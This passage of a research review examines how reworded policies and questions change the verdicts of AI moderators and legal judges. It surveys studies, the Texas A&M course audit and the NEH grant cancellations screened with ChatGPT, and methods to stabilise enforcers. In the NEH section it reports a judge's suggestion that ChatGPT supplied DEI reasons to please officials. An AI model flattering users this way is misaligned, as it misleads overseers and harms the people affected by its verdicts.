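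The evidence on newer models comes from *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, who collected new human judgments on similar insurance scenarios and tested GPT-5 with fewer versions of the question. Two of the three also worked on the earlier study, so the follow-up is not fully independent. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to the changes but still matched people's judgments poorly. An enforcer that is consistent but inaccurate may be harder to correct than an erratic one, because testers who only compare wordings would not detect its errors.

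### Two thousand paraphrases of each dispute

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi (2025) varied more of the text but used fewer cases. The five cases were contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used to argue that language models could help courts read contracts. Claude 3.5 wrote 2,000 paraphrases of each, rewording the scenario, the question and the disputed term. Choi concluded that the models' judgments were highly sensitive to phrasing, the choice of model, and the method used to turn output into a verdict.

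In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reply that Choi measured how widely the models' probabilities spread, not how often a verdict changed. From Choi's published figures, they estimated how often GPT-4.1's verdict flipped when the prompt was paraphrased. The flip rate was at most 1.8% in one dispute and 3.0% in another, 2–9% in a third, and 28–52% and 31–47% in the last two.

The estimates come from researchers defending their own proposal, but the pattern is plausible. The flip rate varied more than tenfold across the five disputes, even though all of them came from contested appeals. An average flip rate would describe none of them well. It would also be a poor description for an enforcer whose cases range from blatant violations to borderline ones.

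The flip rate also depended on how the verdict was read. In one dispute, GPT-4.1 flipped on at least 28% of paraphrases when the verdict came from the probability of its first word, but on at most 3.5% when it came from the confidence the model stated. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which first-word probabilities often disagreed with the answers models went on to write. Purushothama and colleagues compared the two by hand for their own yes-or-no questions and found the first-word method more reliable there. They add that Choi's paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, so some flips may reflect a change in meaning.

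Arbel and Hoffman also argue that people vary more than models do. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21–23 percentage points from the human average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. But the wording of each question stayed the same, so these figures can't show whether rewording changes people's answers less than models' answers.

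### Changing the contract itself

Arbel and Hoffman also tested whether models respond when the meaning of a text changes. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed accordingly.

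However, the models relied heavily on what contracts usually say. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about deals and one-third to the specific language of the contract. Accuracy was almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and about 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual. An AI enforcer may have the same weakness when a policy departs from common practice, such as when a hunting forum allows rifle ads. But predicting a missing term is harder than applying a written one.

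### The same case, twenty times

A model's answers to a legal question can vary a lot between reruns, even when the wording stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one of the judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case, changed the names and set out both sides' arguments with equal strength. Three other models then decided each case 20 times at temperature zero, reasoning step by step.

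They call a question unstable if even one of the 20 answers differs from the rest. This is stricter than measuring rerun noise, which is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If one answer out of 20 differs, 10% of the pairs disagree, and if the answers split evenly, 53% do. The third column below uses these limits to estimate the range in which each model's rerun noise must lie.

| Model | Unstable questions | Implied rerun noise | Agreement with the court |
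|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% |

The paper reports that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the court slightly more often than chance, but it calculates its margin of error, about one point, as if each model's 10,000 answers were independent. Those answers covered only 500 different questions, so the true margin is closer to four points, and none of the models did clearly better or worse than chance. The judges had disagreed on these cases, so high accuracy was unlikely.

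A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how much weight each answer gave the arguments. In one case, all three models gave inconsistent answers on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", a standard that leaves a lot to judgment. Such flips are defensible, unlike those on clear cases, but they still change which side wins.

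The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the number expected if their instability were unrelated. Their answers were much more alike, matching 70–79% of the time. Given how rarely the models agreed with the court, they would have agreed with one another only about half the time if their errors were independent. This may be because the summaries accidentally favoured one side, or because similar training led the models to similar answers.

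### Newer tests

These models are now old. Evidence that reasoning helps is encouraging but mixed. In the same study, o1 was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, a lower rate than GPT-4o's, even though o1 ran at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly stable on the insurance scenarios. But *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional arguments and found that logically irrelevant features strongly influenced all of them, including the reasoning models. Fewer than 70% of 196,000 evaluations were correct. The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some medium-sized models without reasoning.

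*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tests ten models on 123 contracts to see whether they still answer a question correctly when other questions about the same contract appear beside it. This is another change that should not affect the answer. The test is relevant to platforms that check a post against several rules in a single prompt.

### How people handle wording

People also disagree about whether a rewording preserves the meaning of a legal text. *LexFlip* (2026) analyses ratings of 297 insurance clauses simplified by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students scored each one from 1 to 10 for how well it kept the legal meaning. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.10 when only identical scores counted and 0.33 when close scores earned partial credit. A simple formula based on word counts and shared words predicted the ratings about as well as one student's scores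 did, so the students may have reacted partly to how different the text looked. Deciding whether a clause is equivalent is probably easier than scoring it out of ten, but these results are another reason to be cautious about relying on people to certify rewordings.

Waldon and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that people overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract. A moderator who finds a reworded rule clear may therefore be wrong about how colleagues will read it.

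Judges respond to things that the law tells them to ignore. Spamann and Klöhn asked judges to decide an appeal, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. *Judge AI* (2026), the later version of the paper, reports that the model mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations and the judges in 61% of theirs. Three judges voted to reverse a conviction although their written reasons supported affirming it. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study by Eren and Mocan in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

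None of these experiments gave people the same rule in different words. The closest comparison is still *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, where human annotators were more consistent across rewordings than the models. The instructions in that study were short, so the gap might differ for long rules or newer models. The evidence suggests that people may be less sensitive than models to the phrasing of a rule, but more sensitive to sympathy, mood and other influences outside the text.

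### Shared errors and ways to correct them

Human errors are also easier to notice when many people apply the same rule. Suppose a platform rewrites an exemption and one in ten readers now misses it. With 200 moderators, about 20 would apply the rule wrongly, and their decisions would conflict with their colleagues'. If the platform instead uses one model that fails to apply the exemption, every similar post could get the wrong decision, with no conflicting decisions to reveal the mistake. A badly written guideline can mislead most human moderators too, but people who are unsure what it means can ask its author.

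Using several models gives less protection than using several people if the models lean the same way. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers broadly matched people's but varied less and tended to favour governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. Discussion between models may not restore the missing disagreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models reached agreement more often than the human groups they imitated.

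Courts have ways of handling disagreement that a single AI verdict lacks. Objections can reverse a change of wording, as they did with "shall" in the rule on summary judgment. Appeal judges deliberate in panels, and a dissent shows the losing side that the question was close. A model that gives one confident answer can hide such ambiguity, a concern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise about legal uses of AI.

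But a model's inconsistency is easier to measure, because a model, unlike a judge, can decide the same case 20 times without remembering its earlier decisions. Arbel and Hoffman point out that courts can use such measurements to decide when to distrust a model. A lawyer could also exploit the ease of rerunning a model by trying many wordings and showing the court only the one that produced a favourable answer, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

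## Reports from systems in use

Public accounts of AI enforcers rarely include enough detail to show how a change in wording affected decisions. Two American cases come closest, because a newspaper obtained internal emails in one and a lawsuit revealed the full prompt in the other.

### A course audit in Texas

In September 2025, Korry Castillo, chief strategy officer of the Texas A&M University System, was testing an AI tool for reviewing course materials. She asked it how many courses at one of the system's regional universities discussed feminism. According to records that The Texas Tribune obtained, she got a different number each time she slightly reworded the question.

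Castillo suggested to colleagues that either the tool was "learning from my previous queries" or staff needed to fine-tune their requests. The deputy chief information officer warned that the tool had "an inherent risk of inaccuracy", which training could reduce but probably not eliminate.

The system had promised to audit courses at all 12 of its universities. That month, a lesson on gender identity at its main campus had caused a conservative outcry, a professor had lost their job, and the university's president had resigned. Officials said the course had not matched its catalogue description and that the audit would ensure students knew what they were signing up for. In November, the governing board also required university presidents to approve any course that might appear to advocate "race and gender ideology". At the same meeting, an official said the system would use AI tools to examine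 courses under "consistent, evidence-based criteria". Castillo expected about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries each semester, so they could ask about the same course in many different wordings.

The system told the Tribune that it was still testing the tool, which used OpenAI's services, and that people would make any decisions about courses. It said its tests covered the "accuracy, relevance and repeatability of the prompts". The article includes no test results, and officials did not provide the search terms they planned to use.

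### Possible causes of the changing counts

In this audit, the question corresponds to the policy, each course is a case, and the count is the number of courses that receive a "yes". The wording may well have changed some of those verdicts, but the emails do not establish this. They don't mention Castillo asking the same question twice, so nobody can separate the effect of the wording from the variation between identical runs.

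Her first explanation is also possible in one sense. If she asked every question in the same conversation, the model's input for each new question would have included the earlier questions and answers. The tool may also have searched a database and passed only some course descriptions to the model, in which case rewording a question could have changed which ones it received.

The exact questions are not public, and some slight changes in wording would change a question's meaning. A course on Victorian novels might mention feminism in one week's reading without being about feminism, so a tool could be right to count it when asked which courses mention feminism and to leave it out when asked which courses are about feminism.

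Counts also don't show how many verdicts changed between phrasings. If one phrasing returned 40 courses and another returned 45, the verdicts could differ on as few as five courses or, if the lists had no course in common, as many as 85.

A keyword search for "feminism" would return the same number of courses every time, but it would miss a course on women's suffrage whose description never used the word. A language model can include that course, but only by judging what "discuss feminism" covers, and this judgment can vary with the phrasing. Experts told the Tribune that small changes in a question can produce different results because these tools generate likely sequences of words. The wording could therefore have caused the differences, but the same process can also give different answers to identical questions.

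The Tribune also describes a review at Texas State University, where administrators asked professors to reword the courses. They supplied a prompt for an AI writing assistant to find language signalling advocacy or "ideological commitments" and suggest three replacements. They also proposed more neutral titles, such as "Race and Public Health in America" for a course called "Combating Racism in Healthcare". An AI audit that received only titles and descriptions might flag the original version of a course and pass the reworded one, even if the professor taught the same classes. The wording of a course, as well as the wording of the policy, can therefore change the verdict.

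### Screening humanities grants with ChatGPT

The second case is much better documented. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, together worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Scholarly associations, a writers' group and individual grant holders sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

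President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each recent grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then took over the review.

One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

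Some of the answers are hard to defend under any definition. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for projects to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany. Fortune (2026) reports another "Yes" for a museum's new heating and cooling system, which ChatGPT linked to "providing greater access to diverse audiences".

The prompt may have contributed to such answers by requiring each reply to begin with "Yes" or "No", which put the verdict before the explanation. Unless Fox used a version of ChatGPT that reasons before replying, the explanations could only justify verdicts the model had already given.

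### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

The American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT. According to McMahon, officials labelled 1,057 grants as DEI and cancelled them on that basis. The 1,057 include grants that NEH staff had rated as connected to DEI, which Fox labelled without relying on ChatGPT, so 1,057 divided by 1,162 (91%) is not the share of descriptions to which ChatGPT answered "Yes".

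The other published counts allow a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT answered "Yes." Officials listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared about 40, about 1,517 in total. Of these, 1,057 had a DEI label and about 460 did not. If ChatGPT had answered "No" for all 460, it would have answered "Yes" for about 700 of the 1,162 descriptions, or 60%.

A "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. The officials later canceled most of the remaining grants from the Biden administration, so only about 40 of the 460 survived. Asking ChatGPT a narrower question would have changed the recorded reason for many cancellations but might have saved few grants. It could still have made some difference, because a grant labeled DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep.

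### A broader question than the staff's

One provision of the president's order required agencies to identify organisations that had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, and NEH staff rated grants by how far they promoted DEI. Fox's question used the phrase "relate at all to", which covers much more. A history of racist violence relates to exclusion but does not necessarily advance a DEI programme. Fox's question changed both the scope and the threshold of the policy, in the terms Weng and colleagues use for rewordings. An enforcer that followed the question correctly should have flagged more grants than the staff did.

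Some of the surprising verdicts may therefore be faithful answers to a question that set almost no minimum threshold. The ratings alone don't show how much of the gap between the staff and ChatGPT came from the wording, because the two also differed in what they knew about the grants and how they interpreted DEI.

Particular words in the descriptions may have mattered too. A whaling museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT's explanation repeated the word and described it as matching DEI principles. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas. McMahon treats this comparison as evidence of discrimination by race. Because the two projects were about different people, the comparison does not test the effect of rewording.

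### Why the court treated the prompt as the government's act

The government argued that there was no constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, partly because DOGE had chosen ChatGPT for the task, written the question and decided what it should look for. In her view, the only purpose of asking whether a grant related at all to DEI was to identify views that the government disliked.

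McMahon also relied on how the officials used ChatGPT's answers. Fox copied its explanations word for word into the spreadsheets used to select grants. He called the answers an intermediate step, but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. The acting head of the NEH, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but the officials refused. McMahon concluded that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. She compared the government's excuse to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a court filing.

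This reasoning does not depend on whether ChatGPT was sensitive to wording. Even if it had given the same verdicts for every equivalent wording of the question, the officials would still have chosen what to ask and acted on the answers.

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, so the cancellations would have been unlawful however Fox had phrased the prompt. She permanently barred the administration from terminating the grants, as Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

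### Running the descriptions again

*Federal Government Used ChatGPT for Decision to Cut Grant at North Carolina* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026) describes a 248-page document from the lawsuit that lists more than 1,100 of the prompts with ChatGPT's responses. Researchers could reword these prompts and run them again to test how much the phrasing mattered, but no one appears to have published such a test.

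A useful test would start by running Fox's exact prompt several times, each in a new conversation, to measure how much the verdicts vary when the wording stays the same. The next step would be to try an equivalent question, such as "Is the following related in any way to DEI?", and a narrower one, such as "Is the main purpose of the following to promote DEI?" Most verdicts should stay the same under the equivalent question, and many should change from "Yes" to "No" under the narrower one. The version of ChatGPT that Fox used in March 2025 may no longer be available, so the test might have to use a newer one.

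The same test could examine McMahon's suggestion in the ruling that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons to call grants DEI to please the officials, having inferred from their repeated requests that they wanted such reasons. If so, asking "Is the following unrelated to DEI?" might reverse some of the verdicts. Reversals would not necessarily confirm the suggestion, though, because in the experiments on insurance clauses, models also handled negative questions inconsistently when no answer would obviously please the user.

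The case is evidence that the officials' choice of question had serious consequences, but without such a test, it doesn't show what would have happened if they had asked an equivalent question.

### Advice from people who write moderation policies

In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) report that they found language models "quite brittle" at applying policies and likely to lose track of longer instructions. They draw on their own experiments and their time leading safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook.

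Much of their advice concerns layout. They recommend headings, lists and bold type for key terms, and report that policies without this formatting usually gave worse results, even when well written. Palla and colleagues' experiment at Spotify partly supports this, since the version with bullet points and sections gave the most accurate results.

Willner and Chakrabarti also advise policy writers to choose the order of categories deliberately. They compare a policy to a stack of sieves, in which a post that fits an early category never reaches the later ones. They generally recommend putting the most common categories first, which often means starting with what the platform allows. If missing a particular kind of violation would be especially serious, they suggest moving that category up to bias the model towards it. Weng and colleagues count a similar effect as a failure when it follows from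 moving an exception, but Willner and Chakrabarti treat it as a way to tune the enforcer. An editor who rearranged one of their policies for readability could therefore undo a deliberate choice.

In some of their examples, the order of the steps is part of the rule. Their sample hate-speech policy has the model check first whether a text is non-hateful and stop if it is. Reordering those steps could change the correct verdict for a text that fits more than one category, so the reordered policy would not be equivalent to the original.

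The sample policy also shows how an ordinary edit might arise. One section lists what counts as a hate crime, but its last item describes threats that do *not* count because they target people without a protected characteristic. A careful editor would move that item to the list of exclusions just above. The rule would stay the same, but moving an exception affected most of the small judges in Weng and colleagues' experiment.

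Willner and Chakrabarti admit that policies written this way can be repetitive and hard for people to read, so a platform may keep one version for its model and another for its users and human moderators. It would then need to check that the two versions state the same rules, and to check each edit to the model's version.

Their article dates from January 2024, when they considered language models too slow and expensive for most live moderation. OpenAI and others have since started using such models, and newer models may need less careful formatting. The article also gives no figures for how much any of its recommendations helped.

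### The missing flip rates

None of these accounts includes a flip rate (the share of verdicts that change when a policy is reworded) from live moderation. Palla and colleagues' paper is the closest to a platform's own disclosure, but neither it nor OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard reports one at all.

A platform could measure how often a new wording changes verdicts before adopting it, by running both versions on the same day's posts but applying only the original verdicts to users. Laboratory results are a poor substitute because researchers often select difficult or evenly balanced cases, while most posts on a real platform are harmless. Human moderators may also overturn some changed verdicts before they affect anyone, and only the platform's own records could show how often.

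## Trials of ways to reduce the effect of wording

Developers have tried to make enforcers more consistent by changing how they train the model, settling on one interpretation of the policy in advance, combining several verdicts, or having the enforcer decide from past cases instead of the policy's text. Many of the trials measured only accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change.

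### Training on lists of rules that keep changing

A guard model trained on one fixed list of rules can learn shortcuts, such as which position in the list usually matters. *LPG* describes a guard whose training removes this shortcut. For each of about 40,000 cases, the researchers drew four to ten rules from a larger collection, including any rule the case broke, and shuffled them. In 30% of cases, they also added one or two rules from a different dataset, so the guard almost never saw the same list twice.

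The guard also had to name the rule, answering "unsafe, policy 4" instead of just "unsafe". A rule's number changes from list to list, so the guard has to match the case to the rule's text to get the number right. Naming the rule also helps an operator see which rule the guard cited if a verdict flips after an edit.

Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more consistent when the rules were shuffled, but it raised the average time per case from 0.24 to 8.4 seconds. LPG replaces most of this reasoning with ten "latent" steps, in which the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without producing words. LPG took 0.75 seconds per case.

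On the modified DynaBench, with its shuffled lists and removed rules, LPG was 72.2% accurate. A version trained on the same data without latent steps scored 68.1%, and Qwen3-4B, the model LPG started from, scored 63.1%. The training data therefore seems to account for about five points of the gain and the latent steps for about four. The researchers did not separately test the effect of naming the rule. On the original DynaBench, LPG had an F1 of 61.3% and the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard had 69.9%, so LPG was worse at finding violations in lists like those DynaGuard had trained on.

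The training varies which rules appear and their order, but varies their wording much less. The researchers rewrote each dataset's categories as short commands and reused those sentences. They did not test LPG on paraphrased rules or report how often its own verdicts flipped when they shuffled the rules.

### Training on policies that contradict each other

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) later built a model specifically for applying written policies, described in *CoPE*. They trained it on the same posts under policies that required different labels. For example, a joke about a group's accent might break a broad hate-speech policy but not one that bans only threats. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would label the joke the same way under both policies, and so get one of them wrong.

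The training covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each subject, the team wrote a moderately strict policy and four stricter or more lenient ones, all phrased differently. For some subjects, they then made three to five small changes to each policy, such as dropping one protected group, and left the rest of the text untouched, so the model had to notice a few words that changed the rule.

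CoPE has 9 billion parameters and returns a single 0 or 1 in less than 0.2 seconds on a data-centre chip. On posts and policy variations not used in its training, its F1 for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Its F1 for harassment was lower, at 73%, but GPT-4o's was 30%.

These tests measure accuracy under each policy and do not compare equivalent wordings. The training set also has only one wording of each policy, so it contains no direct examples of different texts stating the same rule. It mainly trains the model to respond to changes in meaning.

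The AI Security Lab at the Chinese company Ant Group tried to train *SingGuard* (2026), a guard for text and images, to change its verdict when a change to the rules altered the correct label and to keep it otherwise. During training, SingGuard saw cases under the full list of rules, part of the list, a single rule, or rules that the developers had merged or rephrased. The developers also edited some rules, for example by adding an exemption, and then worked out the correct label again.

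When the developers tested SingGuard on policies with added or deleted rules, it was right about 74% of the time in its slower reasoning mode, compared with about 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. A guard could do better on that test without becoming more consistent when someone paraphrases a rule.

One part of the training may even make SingGuard less sensitive to a policy's details. The developers generated some of the reasoning examples from detailed rules with exceptions, then paired them with shorter prompts that could contain little more than rule titles. This may teach the guard to assume a standard meaning for a familiar title, such as "Violence", that a platform might define more narrowly. The training also required a lot of data, about 3.1 million examples, more than a million of them with written reasoning.

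### Rewriting a policy until two versions agree

Changing the model is not the only option. Chakrabarti and colleagues also used paraphrases to find and fix unclear language in the policies themselves, in a process they call binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it with different wording but the same meaning, format and length.
2. An AI moderation tool labels the same posts under both versions.
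3. People review only the posts that received different labels.
4. They revise the original policy to remove the ambiguity, and the process starts again.

The team stopped when the labels from the two versions agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Any platform could use this method without training a model, and reviewers don't have to read posts on which both versions agree.

Two versions of a policy can have an F1 of 0.9 and still produce many flips. Suppose an AI enforcer flags 500 of 1,000 posts under each version, and 450 of those are the same. The F1 is 0.9, but 100 verdicts differ. If it flags only 50 posts under each version and 45 are the same, the F1 is still 0.9, but only 10 verdicts differ. A platform that wants a stable policy should therefore set a limit on the flip rate as well as on F1.

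The process also misses any error that both versions produce, because nobody reviews posts with matching labels. It clarifies the wording for one particular tool, here based on GPT-4, and another model might misinterpret different phrases.

### Training for the same score on every paraphrase

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guards directly for consistency, but they paraphrased the chatbot response being judged, not the policy. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

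The method needs no human labels. A small language model writes several paraphrases of a response and discards those it classifies as different in meaning. The guard scores each remaining paraphrase. The training program then sets one target score for the whole group and adjusts the guard so that every score moves closer to it.

The choice of target matters. When the researchers used the average score, the guards changed their decisions less often, but partly because their scores drifted towards "safe". This is a mild form of the failure in which a guard becomes perfectly consistent by approving everything. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of responses with human labels, fell by about 1%.

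Pinneri and Louizos therefore made the target depend on how the scores were spread. If a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest, they set the target at the 25th percentile, so that those few could not pull the whole set towards "safe". If a few scored much lower, they used the 75th percentile, and if the spread was roughly even, they used the 40th. With these targets, accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards. Llama Guard 3's accuracy, for example, rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

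The table shows two sets of flip rates before and after this training. A response counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases receives a different verdict. The last column covers responses the guard rated clearly safe, paraphrased in styles not used in the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk.

| Guard | Average flip rate | Flip rate on clearly safe responses, new styles |
|---|---|---|
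| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The averages in the middle column make the guards look less stable than they were. They give equal weight to three groups of responses, those the guard rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Before training, every guard flipped on fewer than 1% of its clearly safe responses, and that group was probably by far the largest. The larger Granite Guardian flipped on 0.06% of its clearly safe responses, so that group must have contained at least 1,500 responses.

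The evidence that the improvement carries over to new styles is mixed, although Pinneri and Louizos conclude that it does. In the new styles, all six guards flipped less often than before on clearly unsafe responses, but three of them flipped more often on clearly safe ones.

The paper also recommends temperature scaling, which uses one formula to make all of a guard's scores more or less extreme. The formula never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't change a verdict, and every response that flipped before still flips. ShieldGemma's flip rate on ambiguous responses fell from 50% to 3% because the method counts some of the flipped responses in a different group.

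### Whether this would work for paraphrased policies

There is little reason to expect training on paraphrased responses to make a guard more consistent when someone rewords its policy. The training varied only the response, so it never penalised a guard for depending on the policy's wording. A developer could instead paraphrase the policy, keep the case the same, and train the guard to give the case the same score under every version.

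The main difficulty would be making sure that the paraphrases were equivalent. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the filter accepted a pair, the human ratings agreed only 64% of the time. Accepting only pairs that the filter scored as almost certainly equivalent raised agreement to 92%, but the filter then accepted less than 7% of the pairs that people considered equivalent.

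Errors of this kind would do more damage in a policy than in a chatbot's reply. The paper lists "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", but the first rule lets authorised people in. A guard trained to treat the two as the same would learn to ignore that exception. Training would also need pairs of policies that require different verdicts, like those used for CoPE and SingGuard, so that the guard did not learn to ignore the policy altogether.

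### Compiling a rubric into a fixed checklist

An enforcer that rereads its policy for every case may interpret it differently each time. RULERS, the system described in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, is designed to prevent this by interpreting a grading rubric only once. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items and specifies what evidence each item needs. The system then locks the checklist and uses it for every text.

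The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes sentences in support. A program checks that the quotes appear in the text. If five items about organisation received 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text would get 6 out of 10 for organisation. A final step compares the judge's scores with people's scores for 200 texts and corrects the judge's scores if they are too harsh or too lenient.

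Once the checklist is locked, rewording the rubric changes nothing until someone compiles it again. But compiling the same rubric can produce a different checklist each time. The researchers compiled a rubric for summaries three times and got 20 items each time, but the number of items that required a quoted sentence averaged 11.7 with a standard deviation of 7.2. With locking, this variation occurs only once, before any grading, and a person can read and correct the checklist.

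The researchers tested RULERS with the original rubric, a reordered version and a paraphrased one, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on four collections of texts. Its agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady, while methods that relied more directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more. The experiment tested the effect of rewording directly, but it measured only average agreement, not changes in the scores of individual texts.

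The final correction, and not only the locked checklist, may have made the scores steadier. If a paraphrase made the judge score every text one point lower, the correction could add the point back. Another method that adjusted its scores afterwards was also steadier than the rest. When the researchers removed the locking and kept the other steps, agreement with human scores fell in all four collections, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each drop was less than one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain any one of them.

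RULERS used two to four times as many tokens as simply asking the judge for a score. Each new grading task also needs its own checklist and set of human-scored texts.

### Turning rules into code

Some rules can be written as ordinary computer programs. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that cybersecurity teams increasingly use "policy as code", which means writing policies in a form that software can enforce. Researchers have since used this approach to restrict which tools an AI agent may use.

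Suppose a shop's policy requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100. A programmer can write a check that blocks any refund over $100 that no manager has approved. The check takes almost no computing power, and it gives the same result every time, even if someone rewords the staff handbook.

Code also makes it possible to prove that two versions of a rule are equivalent. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. A programmer could use one to search for a refund that one version allows and the other blocks. If an editor had changed the refunds that need approval from "above $100" to "$100 or more", the solver would return an unapproved refund of exactly $100. If it proved that no such refund existed, the two versions would agree on every possible case. Testing a language model on a sample of cases can't prove that it would decide every case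 the same way under both versions.

Someone still has to translate the policy into code. If a language model does it, the policy's wording can affect the program, although people can check the program before using it. The translator also has to resolve every ambiguity in the policy. When critics objected to "should" in the rewritten American rule on summary judgment, the committee restored "shall" without settling whether a judge may refuse, but a program would have to specify this.

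The larger problem is that many rules require judgement. Under Weng and colleagues' lenient policy, sharing data is unsafe if it causes significant harm. A program can check whether a recipient is on an approved list, but it can't easily check for harm. A developer could substitute a list of sensitive data types, such as home addresses, but the program would then treat a shop owner's published address the same as the address of someone hiding from a stalker.

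The developer could instead use a language model to judge harm and code for the rest. The verdict would then depend on wording again, but only for the question of harm. RULERS similarly has the judge mark criteria that no quotation can fully support, but the system lowers its confidence or flags the text for human review.

### Voting across wordings and judges

A platform could also write several equivalent versions of its policy, run the enforcer under each, and follow the majority. Suppose the enforcer is wrong on 10% of cases under each of three versions, and its errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two versions are wrong:

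3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With five versions it would be about 0.9%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because every version goes to the same model. If the model doesn't recognize a word as a slur, it will probably miss it under every version. Suppose that 6% of cases are wrong under every version and that the remaining errors are independent. Each version is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority of three is now wrong on 6.5% of cases. The majority of five is wrong on 6.1%, and adding more versions cannot bring the figure below 6%.

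Voting can still make verdicts more stable, even when it doesn't make them much more accurate. The table shows how often two single wordings would lead to different verdicts on the same case, and how often two separate panels of five wordings would. It assumes that a platform draws its wordings at random from all the equivalent ones.

| Share of wordings under which the verdict is "unsafe" | Two single wordings disagree | Two panels of five disagree |
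|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% |
| 75% | 38% | 19% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% |

Voting helps most when a clear majority of wordings already agree. It helps little when they divide almost evenly, but a close vote can identify these cases. A panel of five wordings would split three to two on 58% of the cases in the bottom row and only 8% of those in the top row. The platform could send cases with close votes to a human moderator.

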